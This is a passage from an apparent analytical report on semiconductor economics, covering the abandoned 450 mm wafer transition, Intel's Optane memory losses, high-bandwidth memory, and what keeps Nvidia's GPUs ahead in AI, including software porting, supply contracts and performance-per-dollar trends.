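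EUV came too late for the study but follows the same pattern. In the mid-2000s it belonged in the bottom row, because its source, masks and resists were not ready and DUV could still be improved a great deal. By the late 2010s, each further step with DUV required many more exposures, while EUV's source, masks and resists were nearly ready. EUV then spread through leading-edge production within a few years. The framework also fits IBM's Josephson computer, which lacked a cache at a time when silicon was improving at its fastest.

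### Why wafers stayed at 300 millimetres

A wafer 450 millimetres across has (450/300)² = 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one. If processing it cost the same, each chip would cost less than half as much. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chipmakers have stopped beating the 450mm drums* gives the expected saving as 30 percent, which implies that a 450-millimetre wafer would cost about 58 percent more to process. That saving was in line with earlier increases in wafer size, which had cut the cost per unit of area by more than 20 percent, according to IC Insights' *Companies Maximize 300mm, 200mm Wafers; Slow Progress on 450mm* (2015).

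The saving from 450 mm wafers comes from machines that treat the whole wafer at once, such as those that deposit or etch a layer. A scanner prints a wafer one small field at a time, so 2.25 times the area takes about 2.25 times as long. If lithography accounts for a quarter of the cost and saves nothing, the other steps have to become 40 percent cheaper to save 30 percent overall. If lithography's share rises to 40 percent, the same reduction in the other steps saves 24 percent overall. EUV scanners were very expensive, so adopting them made larger wafers less attractive.

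Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in May 2008 to aim for a 450 mm pilot line in 2012 (TSMC, 2008). The toolmakers were unwilling. Montgomery (2008) recalls in *450mm by 2012* that they had paid to develop 300 mm tools and earned much less from them than they had hoped. They also had reason to expect lower sales, because few companies could afford a 450 mm fab. Each fab would need only 44 percent as many machines for the same output, if a new machine handled as many wafers an hour as an old one.

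Toolmakers also had to move to 450-millimetre wafers together, which EUV did not require. A chipmaker can print a few layers with EUV and the rest with DUV, but it can make chips on 450-millimetre wafers only when every machine on the line, from cleaning to inspection, accepts that size. A toolmaker that was ready early would have had no customers, and one late supplier could have held up everyone else.

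Estimates of the total cost varied enormously. The equipment analyst Dan Hutcheson had calculated that toolmakers would have to spend more than $100 billion if costs grew as they had for 300 millimetres. To earn back $100 billion from a 30 percent saving, chipmakers would have needed to apply it to more than $330 billion of production costs, more than the whole industry's chip sales in 2013. In *450-mm*, Hutcheson (2011) treated his earlier estimate as a warning about how not to run the project and called the larger wafer a bargain. He also distrusted forecasts of the return. In an interview with Singer, editor of the trade magazine *Solid State Technology*, he recalled that people had expected scanners to slow from 100 wafers an hour to 50 or 60 at 300 millimetres, but they eventually reached 150.

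Chipmakers invested in the move to 450-millimetre wafers. Evertiq's *Intel buys into ASML* (2012) reports that €553 million of Intel's research money for ASML, two-thirds of the total, was for 450-millimetre tools. A consortium in New York State that included Intel, IBM and GlobalFoundries expected to receive more than 25 machines in 2013, according to its own briefing, G450C (2013).

That year TSMC changed its mind, for reasons its head of research and development, Shang-Yi Chiang, gives in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). He regarded larger wafers mainly as a way for big companies to drive out small ones, since toolmakers would stop offering their best machines in the old size. TSMC had gained from this at 300 millimetres, when its rivals were smaller, but by 2013 its rivals were Intel and Samsung. Chiang guessed that Intel had 8,000 research engineers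 to TSMC's 6,000. If the new wafer occupied 3,000 at each company, Intel would have 5,000 left for other work and TSMC 3,000.

TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, consulted toolmakers, and those who agreed to talk opposed the move to 450 mm wafers. At a private meeting in July 2013, Chiang told Intel and Samsung that TSMC would put advanced processes first. In his account, Intel's head of manufacturing walked out and Intel announced the same priority the next day, which ended the project.

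The 450 mm effort ended less abruptly than Chiang remembers. In May 2014, according to Semiconductor Engineering, Intel still had 450 mm wafers in its plans but said it could not act alone, while Samsung had backed away completely. SemiWiki, a chip industry website, attributes Intel's retreat that year to underused factories and an empty new fab. Silicon Semiconductor reported that ASML paused its work pending firm demand from customers. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reports that the consortium closed at the end of 2016.

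These explanations are compatible. The toolmakers needed orders from all three chipmakers, so any one chipmaker could stop the project. Each also had little to lose by refusing, because 300-millimetre wafers still worked and transistors could keep shrinking on them. Refusing to pay for EUV in 2012, by contrast, would have risked losing the only machine that could replace dozens of DUV exposures.

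The 450-millimetre case qualifies the claim that the industry accepts expensive changes if they preserve its existing investment. Larger wafers would have preserved designs, software and skills but replaced nearly every machine, and a 30 percent saving was not enough to pay for that. This is hard to call a market failure, because the promised gain was modest, the cost was unknown, and the companies had other uses for their engineers.

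### The roadmap and the search for a new switch

For more than two decades the industry used a shared roadmap so that its suppliers would be ready at the same time. American companies published the first one in 1992, and European and Asian companies joined later in the decade to produce the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Committees of engineers looked about 15 years ahead and listed what each node would require of scanners, materials, wiring and other parts. They coloured a requirement red if nobody yet knew how to meet it in manufacturing. A resist maker could then see which problem to work on and when customers would need it solved. Suppliers could still miss the roadmap's deadlines, as they did with EUV.

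The last ITRS report, published in 2016, predicted that shrinking the transistor's gate would stop being worthwhile after 2021, and that manufacturers would then have to stack devices vertically. By 2016 only a few companies were still competing at the leading edge, and they had less reason to share plans. Phones and data centres also needed different kinds of chip, so a single timetable suited fewer customers. The engineers' association IEEE started a successor with a broader scope.

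The industry also organised a search for a switch to replace the CMOS transistor. In 2005 a group of American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, set up the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI) to fund university research, and US government agencies joined them. The NRI aimed to demonstrate such a switch by about 2020.

Much of the interest was in lowering the voltage to save energy. At room temperature, cutting the current through an ordinary transistor tenfold requires lowering the gate voltage by at least 60 millivolts, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. Reducing leakage to a ten-thousandth of the "on" current therefore takes at least 240 millivolts. In a tunnelling transistor, electrons pass through a barrier instead of over it, so this limit does not apply. Other candidates stored information in magnetism instead of electric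 charge.

Dmitri Nikonov and Ian Young of Intel compared the candidates by calculating the area, delay and energy of the same circuits built from each. In *Benchmarking of Beyond-CMOS Exploratory Devices for Logic Integrated Circuits* (2015), they found that tunnelling transistors were the leading low-power option and that the time it takes to reverse a magnet held back magnetic devices. Their calculations assumed idealised devices, but the tunnelling transistors that laboratories built usually carried too little current to switch circuits quickly.

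By 2018 a new programme had replaced the NRI, and no candidate had displaced CMOS. Intel and IBM had strong reasons to want a successor and could compare the candidates fairly with silicon, so their failure to find one suggests that the physics was difficult as well as the economics. More money might still have produced better devices, since the NRI spent millions of dollars a year while a single fab cost billions.

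### New light sources since 2025

Several companies now hope to improve on EUV or replace it. The least disruptive plan comes from xLight, an American start-up that wants to keep ASML's scanners but replace the tin-droplet light source with a free-electron laser. In this kind of laser, magnets make a beam of very fast electrons sway from side to side and give off light. One laser could supply several scanners. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to provide up to $150 million for a prototype, so the company had not yet shown that its light could run a scanner in production. Meanwhile, ASML is working to raise the power of its own source to 1,000 watts, four times the power at which its scanners reached 125 wafers an hour.

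Export controls prevent China from buying EUV machines, so it is trying to build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype in Shenzhen had produced EUV light but not yet a working chip, and that the government wanted chips from it by 2028. ASML took 13 years to go from its first trial machines to volume production. A follower knows that the method works and can hire people who have done it, but it still needs suppliers who can make mirrors and other parts to the same standard.

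Another American start-up, Substrate, plans to go further and run its own fabs, using X-rays from a particle accelerator. In October 2025 it announced that it had raised $100 million and published images of printed lines about 12 nanometres wide. It aims to cut the cost of an advanced wafer to about $10,000 by the end of the decade. The images show that its machine can print fine patterns, but not how fast it works or how accurately it aligns one layer with the next.

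Cheaper printing would also leave most of a fab's costs in place. If lithography makes up about a quarter of Bajarin's estimate for equipment at 2 nm, equipment would still cost around $7,000 a wafer even if the scanners were free, before other costs. Substrate would save more if finer printing also removed some etching and deposition steps.

Lace, a Norwegian company, proposes to print chip patterns with helium atoms instead of light. Atoms also behave as waves, and a helium atom moving at 1,800 metres a second has a wavelength of about 0.06 nanometres, far too short to limit the size of a transistor. TechInsights reported on Lace's presentation at the main lithography conference of 2026, along with work on light of shorter wavelength than EUV. It objected that much of the infrastructure all these proposals would need did not yet exist.

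## Optane: a new memory that never reached the volume it needed

Between 2017 and 2022, Intel sold a memory called Optane that stored data in a different material from other memory chips. Intel had developed its technology, 3D XPoint (pronounced "cross point"), with Micron, one of the three large makers of ordinary memory. Unlike IBM's Josephson computer, 3D XPoint went into mass production and worked in customers' data centres. It still lost money every year for which figures exist, so it is a good case for studying how much low volume can hold back a new device.

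### A memory between DRAM and flash

A computer holds the data it is working on in DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second and loses everything when the power goes off. Flash memory, used in solid-state drives (SSDs), traps the charge so that it keeps data without power. It costs much less per gigabyte than DRAM, but takes around a thousand times as long to read.

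A 3D XPoint cell stores a bit as electrical resistance. A short, strong pulse of current melts a speck of glassy material, which cools too quickly to form crystals and so has high resistance. A longer, gentler pulse lets crystals form, which lowers the resistance. Intel denied at launch that 3D XPoint was phase-change memory, a technology it had studied since the 1960s, but engineers who later took the chips apart found a well-known phase-change alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium.

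Intel and Micron (2015) announced a chip with 128 billion such cells in two layers, each cell at the crossing of two perpendicular wires. Every cell also contains a selector, a switch that conducts only above a certain voltage. To read one cell, the chip can put half the necessary voltage on its row and the opposite half on its column. Only the cell where the two wires cross receives the full voltage, and the selectors block current through its neighbours. The cells therefore need no transistors, so they take up less space and manufacturers can stack them.

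The companies described the new memory as up to 1,000 times faster than flash and ten times denser than DRAM. Two years later, in the presentation *3D XPoint*, the memory analyst Handy (2017) quoted them as claiming only twice the density of DRAM. Handy also found that an Optane SSD was just seven or eight times as fast as a flash SSD, because delays in the drive's interface and the operating system's storage software offset most of the time saved.

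To avoid that delay, Intel began selling Optane modules that plugged into DRAM slots in 2019. *Basic Performance Measurements of the Intel Optane DC Persistent Memory Module* (2019) gives the read times for DRAM and Optane below. The prices are based on Micron's early estimate that the new memory would cost half as much as DRAM and four to five times as much as flash.

| | DRAM | Optane module | Flash SSD |
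|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a random read | 81 nanoseconds | 305 nanoseconds | roughly 100,000 nanoseconds |
| Price per gigabyte (DRAM = 1) | 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.1 |
| Keeps data without power | No | Yes | Yes |

Optane was weakest at writing data. *A Prompt Report on the Performance of Intel Optane DC Persistent Memory* (2020) measured its bandwidth (the amount of data moved per second) at 37 percent of DRAM's for reading, but only 8 percent when the processor also wrote data back. Adding Optane modules to a server of that generation also cut the speed of all its memory, including the DRAM, by about 9 percent, according to ServeTheHome's *Glorious Complexity of Intel Optane DIMMs and Micron Exiting 3D XPoint*.

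### What software had to change

Customers could use the modules in a mode that required no changes to their programs. The server treated Optane as ordinary memory and kept recently used data in a smaller amount of DRAM, but it lost everything in memory when the power failed, as it would with DRAM alone.

To keep data through a power failure, programs had to be written for Optane. A processor holds recent changes in its caches and may write them to memory in a different order from the program's. Suppose a program adds a customer record and then updates an index to point to it. If the power fails after the index reaches Optane but before the record does, the index will point to a record that doesn't exist. This doesn't matter with DRAM, which loses both. Programmers therefore had to add instructions that made the processor write changes to Optane in the right order, and keep a log so that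 the program could repair half-finished work. An industry association drew up a standard programming model for this, but each database still needed new code, and the modules worked only with certain Intel processors.

### Cheaper than DRAM, before it could be cheap to make

Optane was slower than DRAM, so few customers would pay as much for it. In a 2019 report described by the storage news site Blocks and Files, Handy argued that Optane therefore had to cost less than DRAM. At a lower price, the modules were a reasonable choice. Handy calculated that 6 terabytes of memory cost 30 percent less with a mixture of DRAM and Optane than with DRAM alone.

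Making Optane that cheaply was harder. In his presentation, Handy said a memory's cost depends on how many gigabytes fit on a wafer, how much the wafer costs to process, and production volume, which he thought might matter most. The history of flash supports this. TechTarget's *Understand the Intel Optane shutdown* notes that a simple flash chip was always about half the size of a DRAM chip of the same capacity and generation, so it should have been cheaper. Yet flash stayed more expensive until 2004, when its makers were processing about a third as many wafers as DRAM makers.

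Flash reached that volume through cameras and music players, whose makers needed storage that kept data without power, so they could not use DRAM at any price. Optane had no comparable early market. Intel hoped Optane SSDs would build up production before the memory modules arrived, but most buyers decided the extra speed was not worth the higher price.

Intel therefore chose to sell below cost, as critics of lock-in theory would expect. Handy had predicted at least two years of losses and thought that only Intel could afford them. In his example, a maker loses $10 on the memory in each system, but Intel earns an extra $50 on the processor. Micron would have no processor earnings to offset the $10 loss. It would also lose sales of its own profitable DRAM, while Intel had no DRAM sales to lose.

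The price of DRAM more than halved between late 2018 and the end of 2019, just as Intel was launching the Optane modules, and this reduced the most Intel could charge for them. Meanwhile, flash makers kept stacking more layers of cells, and Intel's own flash drives had 144 layers by 2021. Flash makers could etch through a whole stack at once, while each layer of 3D XPoint needed its own printing steps, so adding layers to 3D XPoint saved less money. Greater volume would have lowered Optane's cost, but it is uncertain whether it would have lowered it enough to compete.

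### The losses

Intel (2022) disclosed in its annual report for 2021 that Optane had lost $576 million in 2020. Intel also reported that $392 million in revenue left the flash division when Optane moved to another part of the company. That appears to be Optane's revenue for 2020, although Blocks and Files' *Optane’s 2020 half billion dollar operating loss* (2022) gives it as the 2021 figure.

If the figure is for 2020, Intel spent about $2.47 for every dollar of Optane it sold. At the textbook rate, unit costs fall by a fifth each time cumulative output doubles, so cumulative output would have had to rise sixteenfold for Optane to break even at the same price. The part spent on research would have fallen faster per unit as sales grew, but a further drop in DRAM prices would have raised the required output again.

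Extra processor sales are unlikely to have covered the loss. At Handy's figure of $50 per processor, Intel would have needed to earn the premium on 11.5 million processors. Optane's revenue divided among that many processors is only $34 each, far less than the price of a single module, so Intel probably sold too few modules to equip them all.

Handy's firm, Objective Analysis, estimated that Intel lost more than $7 billion on Optane in total. Intel reported that the division that made both flash and Optane lost about $1.5 billion altogether from 2017 to 2019. If Optane lost $5 billion in those years, flash must have made a profit of $3.5 billion on sales of at most $12.2 billion. Flash was very profitable in 2017 and 2018 but not in 2019, so the estimate looks high unless Intel recorded some of Optane's costs elsewhere.

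Micron gave up on 3D XPoint before Intel did. In 2019 it paid $1.5 billion for Intel's share of their joint fab in Lehi, Utah, according to Electronic Design. This was the only plant able to mass-produce 3D XPoint, so Intel then had to buy its chips from Micron, but it did not order enough to use the plant's full capacity. AnandTech's *Micron Abandons 3D XPoint Memory Technology* reports that the unused capacity cost Micron over $400 million a year. Micron stopped development in March 2021 and sold the fab to Texas Instruments, which wanted it for ordinary silicon chips, for $900 million. Tom's Hardware's *Micron to Sell 3D XPoint Fab to Texas Instruments for $900 Million* (2021) adds that Micron expected another $600 million from tools and other assets. A company that builds a fab for a new device can therefore recover much of its money if the building and machines also suit standard production,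 so it risks less than the full price of the fab.

Intel began winding Optane down in the second quarter of 2022. *Intel To Wind Down Optane Memory Business* (Smith, 2022) reports that Intel wrote off $559 million of unsold stock that quarter. Intel's annual report for the year put the write-off at $723 million (Intel, 2022), nearly twice Optane's apparent revenue in 2020.

In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2022), the chief executive said the company was dropping Optane because it was embracing CXL, a standard for connecting memory and other devices to processors. This only partly explains the decision, because Optane could have used CXL too. But CXL would have made it easier to offer large memories on rival processors, and Intel had hoped that Optane would set its own processors apart. Gwennap (2022), in *Intel Finally Gives Up on Optane*, blames the product itself, which arrived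 two years late and was too expensive for most storage and too slow for server memory. Intel also had less money to spare. The 2020 loss was about 2 percent of Intel's operating profit that year, but that profit fell from $23.7 billion in 2020 to $2.3 billion in 2022.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) entered the market at about the same time and did far better. It stores bits in ordinary DRAM cells, but the manufacturer stacks several DRAM chips, connects them with vertical wires through the silicon, and mounts the stack beside the processor. The short distance leaves room for many more connections. A DRAM module of the time had 64 data lines, while an HBM stack had 1,024. At one gigabit per second on each line, the first stacks delivered 128 gigabytes a second, six times as much as a typical server module.

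| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, produces the first HBM chips, and the industry adopts a standard |
| 2015 | First product: an AMD graphics card with 4 gigabytes of HBM |
| 2016 | Nvidia's P100 brings HBM to data centres, with 16 gigabytes |
| 2022 | Nvidia's H100 carries 80 gigabytes and reads 3.35 terabytes a second |
| 2024 | SK hynix and Micron have sold all their HBM for the year and most of it for 2025 |
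| 2025 | Micron agrees prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply by December |

HBM costs several times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, which nearly confined it to a niche. AMD used it in some later consumer graphics cards, then went back to cheaper memory. In 2020, five years after the first HBM product, most HBM went into a fairly small number of AI and scientific processors. Optane had been on the market for the same length of time when Intel gave up on it.

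HBM's makers could wait for demand because they made the chips in their existing DRAM fabs. They had to pay for new designs and stacking equipment, but if orders fell short they could use the wafers for ordinary DRAM. Micron couldn't do that at Lehi. When demand for AI processors took off in 2023, HBM makers could also convert existing lines, although a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. This helped make other memory scarce. Micron's revenue, from ordinary memory as well as HBM, rose from $27.7 billion in its 2021 financial year to $133.2 billion in 2026.

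### How much did the new material matter?

Optane used a new material, but Intel and Micron also failed with a new arrangement of an existing one, an approach that succeeded elsewhere. Micron announced a stacked DRAM called Hybrid Memory Cube in 2011, and Intel put a version of it in a processor for scientific computing in 2016. That version provided more than 400 gigabytes a second, but both companies had dropped the technology by about 2018, and Micron turned to HBM. Using existing fabs made the idea cheaper to try and to abandon, but did not attract enough customers.

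The difference in demand was at least as important. HBM's makers could charge more than for DRAM because buyers of AI processors could not get its bandwidth any other way, while Optane's makers had to charge less because they were selling a saving. AI would not have given Optane the same opportunity, since a single module could read only 6.6 gigabytes a second and matching the memory bandwidth of one H100 would have taken about 500 modules. Optane's physical limits therefore made its economic problem worse. A new material as fast as DRAM that also kept data without power could have sold at DRAM's price from the start, and might have survived on much lower volume.

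Optane might have sold better in 2026, when DRAM was expensive. Micron's operating profit that year was 76 percent of revenue, compared with 23 percent in 2021, which suggests that memory was selling far above its production cost. Intel could have charged much more for Optane, and some data centres might have welcomed a slower substitute for DRAM. But Intel had stopped development in 2022, and Texas Instruments owned the fab.

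## Nvidia's GPU: what keeps the leading AI architecture in place

Most of the AI processors that created demand for HBM are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Nvidia says its data-centre business, which sells them, took in $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. TSMC makes the GPUs on its standard processes, so a company with a better architecture can use existing fabs. But it also needs customers who will move their software to its chips, a supply of scarce memory and packaging, and a design that is still ahead of Nvidia's when it goes on sale.

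### From graphics to neural networks

Engineers first built GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes, mainly for games. To draw a scene, a GPU multiplies the coordinates of many points by a small matrix (a grid of numbers), then works out the colour of perhaps two million pixels. It repeats the same short calculation for each pixel, and most of these calculations can run at the same time. GPU designers therefore filled the chip with simple arithmetic units, whereas a general-purpose processor uses much of its area to run one sequence of instructions quickly.

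Neural networks happen to need similar work. In a typical layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so computing the layer means multiplying a list of inputs by a matrix of weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes about 17 million multiplications, and most of them can run at once. When the chip processes many lists of inputs together, it can also use each number it fetches from memory many times. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications but involves only 2*n*² numbers, so the chip uses each number *n* times.

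At first, researchers who wanted to use a GPU for other calculations had to write them as graphics operations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a software platform that let people write general programs for its GPUs in a version of the C language. Five years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Training took five to six days. AlexNet won the field's main contest with an error rate of 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up, and other researchers soon switched to neural networks on GPUs.

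### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. One of its examples is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the main methods behind AlexNet by the end of the 1980s, but they had no suitable machine to run them on, and many concluded that the methods did not work. In 2012, a Google team still used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, a Stanford group trained a similar-sized network on three computers with GPUs.

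The wrong architecture explains only part of this delay. The Cray-2, the leading supercomputer of 1985, could do at most 1.9 billion calculations a second, while the two gaming cards used to train AlexNet could do about 3.2 trillion. At that ratio, AlexNet's training would have taken the Cray about 25 years. Probably no architecture could have closed this gap with the silicon of 1985. Researchers also lacked data, since AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Hooker's argument is stronger for the few years before 2012, when suitable GPUs were on sale but few AI researchers used them.

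Hooker also worries about ideas that are losing out today. One possible example is the capsule network, an approach to image recognition that runs poorly on GPUs because its calculations do not reduce neatly to large matrix multiplications. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how such an idea would have done on hardware that suited it.

The main objection is that neural networks won on merit. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind discuss it on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. It draws on the AI researcher Rich Sutton's argument that methods which keep improving with more computing power eventually beat the rest. Neural networks have improved this way for over a decade, which luck alone cannot explain. If everyone uses similar hardware, each improvement to it also benefits everyone. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg reply that this uniformity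 may hide the problem, because nobody notices a missing kind of hardware until someone has an idea that needs it.

Sutton's argument shows that neural networks deserved to succeed, but it cannot show that nothing better was available, because researchers can only test whether a method scales on machines that exist. *First Tragedy, then Parse*, a 2023 paper on the history of language research, points out that researchers can also direct the design of hardware. Nvidia has added circuits to its GPUs specifically for neural networks since 2017, so the fit between the two is no longer an accident.

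### CUDA and moving software to other chips

Most AI researchers use a framework such as PyTorch rather than writing CUDA code. The framework calls kernels, which are short programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. Nvidia and its users have spent years tuning kernels for its GPUs. A rival chip needs its own version of every kernel a customer's program calls, and one slow kernel can slow down the whole program.

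In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how well frameworks worked on different chips. The colleagues included Hooker and Neil Thompson, whose model of specialised chips appears earlier. The team studied PyTorch and two Google frameworks, TensorFlow and JAX. From each it chose the 20 most used functions, plus five at random from each tenth of the popularity ranking, which left 63 to 65 functions per framework after some exclusions. The team then ran the frameworks' own tests of these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and on a version of Google's TPU, a chip designed for neural networks.

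| Framework | Functions that failed some or all tests on the GPU | The same, on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

The paper's best-known finding, that frameworks can lose more than 40 percent of their key functions on other hardware, is based on PyTorch's 44 percent failure rate. That figure includes functions that failed only some of their tests; 17 percent failed completely. Popular functions did no better, with 46 percent of PyTorch's top 20 failing at least partly.

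Of the PyTorch functions the team could time, 81 percent took more than ten times as long on the TPU as on the GPU. One sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU. A gap this large seems more likely to come from a fixed delay, such as the time needed to prepare the program for the chip, than from slow arithmetic, so a long calculation would probably be slowed less. JAX, which Google designed with the TPU in mind, worked well on both chips. This suggests that PyTorch's failures came from a lack of engineering work on running it on the TPU, which more money and time could fix.

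### Porting in 2026

Mince and colleagues tested a 2022 version of PyTorch. Moving to another chip has since become easier for large companies, because most of them now run transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which need a fairly small set of kernels. A company that serves one large model to millions of people can afford to rewrite those kernels, and it can ignore PyTorch's other functions.

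The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has done this for Huawei's Ascend chips. On 20 October 2026, it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei hardware (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). In December it added the code it uses to serve customers on Ascend. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial traffic for the model V4.1 Flash. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the typical reply began after 277 milliseconds and continued at about 138 tokens a second.

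The 277 milliseconds is less impressive than it looks because DeepSeek had already stored the results for 97.2 percent of the input, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). Zhong Xinlong, a researcher the newspaper interviewed, says that DeepSeek had to redesign calculations and communication for Ascend because simply transferring code would have wasted much of the chip's performance. Software for running a finished model is also easier to adapt to a new chip than software for training one. DeepSeek had a strong reason to make the effort, since US export controls limit its access to Nvidia's best chips. Its success shows that a company can leave CUDA for this kind of work, but a company that could buy Nvidia's chips freely might not choose to.

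AI agents can now write and test much of this code. Porting a kernel suits them because an agent can check each new version's answers against the original's and time it to see whether it is faster, so it can try hundreds of variants unaided. Agents are less useful for faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together. Different chips also round numbers differently, so an engineer still has to decide how closely the answers must agree. The time agents save on a complete system is uncertain, and DeepSeek's published results do not separate the agents' contribution from the engineers'.

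For the largest buyers, porting software costs little compared with what they pay for chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so about $7.5 billion of a $10 billion order is gross profit. Even if kernels cost a hundred times Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 a line, rewriting 100,000 lines would cost $110 million. Software is a much stronger reason to stay with Nvidia for small companies and for researchers, who try many unusual functions and cannot hire a team to rewrite them.

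### Supplies bought years ahead

A rival also has to get its chips packaged. CoWoS, TSMC's method for connecting HBM to the computing chip, mounts both on a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. CoWoS was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. HBM then became the scarcer of the two. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers.

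*NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* (Zuhair) cites a projection that Nvidia would take more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026. Its shares of HBM and wafers are less certain because memory makers and TSMC do not publish how they divide these among customers. TrendForce (2026) reported in April that 3 nm wafers had become scarce too, and that Nvidia had secured wafers, packaging and HBM early while competitors such as Google faced delays.

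Nvidia's promises to buy from suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that they reached $390 billion three months later. That would cover more than three years of production costs at the latest quarter's level of about $29 billion, or about a year and a half if costs keep doubling annually. Scott (2026), in Foreign Policy Journal, attributes most of the latest increase to memory and says about $203 billion of the total falls in the financial year that ends in January 2028.

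Some of these contracts pay for new factories. Under one, the Taiwanese company Kinsus will expand its capacity to make substrates for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Substrates are the bases that connect a package to a circuit board. Nvidia expects the full capacity in the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after it announced the agreement. A newcomer that needs a similar expansion would wait about as long, even with a finished design. When demand is this high, manufacturing can therefore delay even a new architecture that uses the standard process. Designs that need little or no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) avoid part of the problem.

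The shortage will probably ease eventually, but Nvidia's finance chief expects it to last at least until early 2028. If demand for AI falls before then, Nvidia will have to pay for parts it cannot sell, and suppliers will have spare capacity to offer its rivals.

The high cost of memory also weakens the argument that new switching devices would make AI chips cheaper. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of AI chips' component costs between early 2024 and late 2025, while the computing silicon stayed at 13 to 14 percent. Production costs are about a quarter of Nvidia's price, so even a device that made the computing silicon free would lower the price by less than 4 percent. A new device would have to be much faster or use much less energy to be worth adopting.

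### How fast AI chips improve

Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year across 24 kinds of AI chip sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It measured each chip's performance by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, so two 8-bit operations count the same as one 16-bit operation. For each quarter, it divided the total performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation.

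If Nvidia's performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, a rival that offers three times as much today and does not improve loses its lead in about 2.8 years. The interval around that growth rate gives a range of 2.2 to 3.6 years. A company that needs three years to design and launch a chip has to aim for 3.3 times Nvidia's current performance per dollar to match Nvidia at launch.

The average covers only twelve quarters, and most of the gain came from one change of chip generation. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the average is also 49 percent a year over the nine years from Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to its GB300 of 2025, which offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave that rate in November 2026, but the sales data stop before the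 sharp rise in memory prices that year, so progress may have slowed since.

### Where the gains come from

Nvidia's published specifications make it possible to split the growth in performance into its main sources. The factors below are approximate and multiply to give the totals.

| Source of gain | P100 (2016) to GB300 (2025) | H100 (2022) to GB200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| More silicon in the package | 2.6 | 2.0 |
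| More transistors per unit of area | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| More bit-operations per transistor | 15 | 1.0 |
| **Total in Epoch AI's measure** | **200** | **2.5** |
| Shorter numbers | 4 (16 to 4 bits) | 2 (8 to 4 bits) |
| **Total in operations per second** | **800** | **5** |

Over the nine years, the largest gain came from getting more work out of each transistor, and much of that gain came from matrix units. On an ordinary GPU, fetching an instruction and its data takes more energy than the multiplication. A matrix unit multiplies two small matrices with one instruction, which spreads the fetching energy over dozens of multiplications. When Nvidia introduced these units in 2017, peak 16-bit performance rose about sixfold in one generation, with only 38 percent more transistors.

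Lower precision helps because neural networks tolerate rounding errors. The circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks roughly with the square of their length in bits, so halving the length can make room for up to four times as many multipliers. Epoch AI's measure removes only a factor of two from this gain and counts the rest as an increase in computing power. For example, the GB300 does 4-bit calculations 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 but is no faster at 8 bits. Epoch AI counts it as 1.5 times as powerful, although a customer who needs 8-bit precision gets no benefit.

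The GB200 improved on the H100 with little help from new transistors, because Nvidia made both on versions of the same TSMC process. A scanner cannot print a chip larger than about 858 square millimetres, so Nvidia joined two large chips in one package. Epoch AI's figures imply that performance rose 2.5-fold while the price rose only about 1.4-fold. Nvidia could afford such a small price increase because the extra silicon costs little compared with what the company charges.

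These sources will not all last, because numbers cannot get much shorter than 4 bits and larger packages need more power and cooling. But Nvidia could also cut its prices. If it lowered its gross margin from 75 percent to 50, its prices would halve and performance per dollar would double without any new technology. A challenger that offers only twice Nvidia's performance per dollar at today's prices could therefore lose its advantage to a price cut.

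### A pace last seen in 2000–2004

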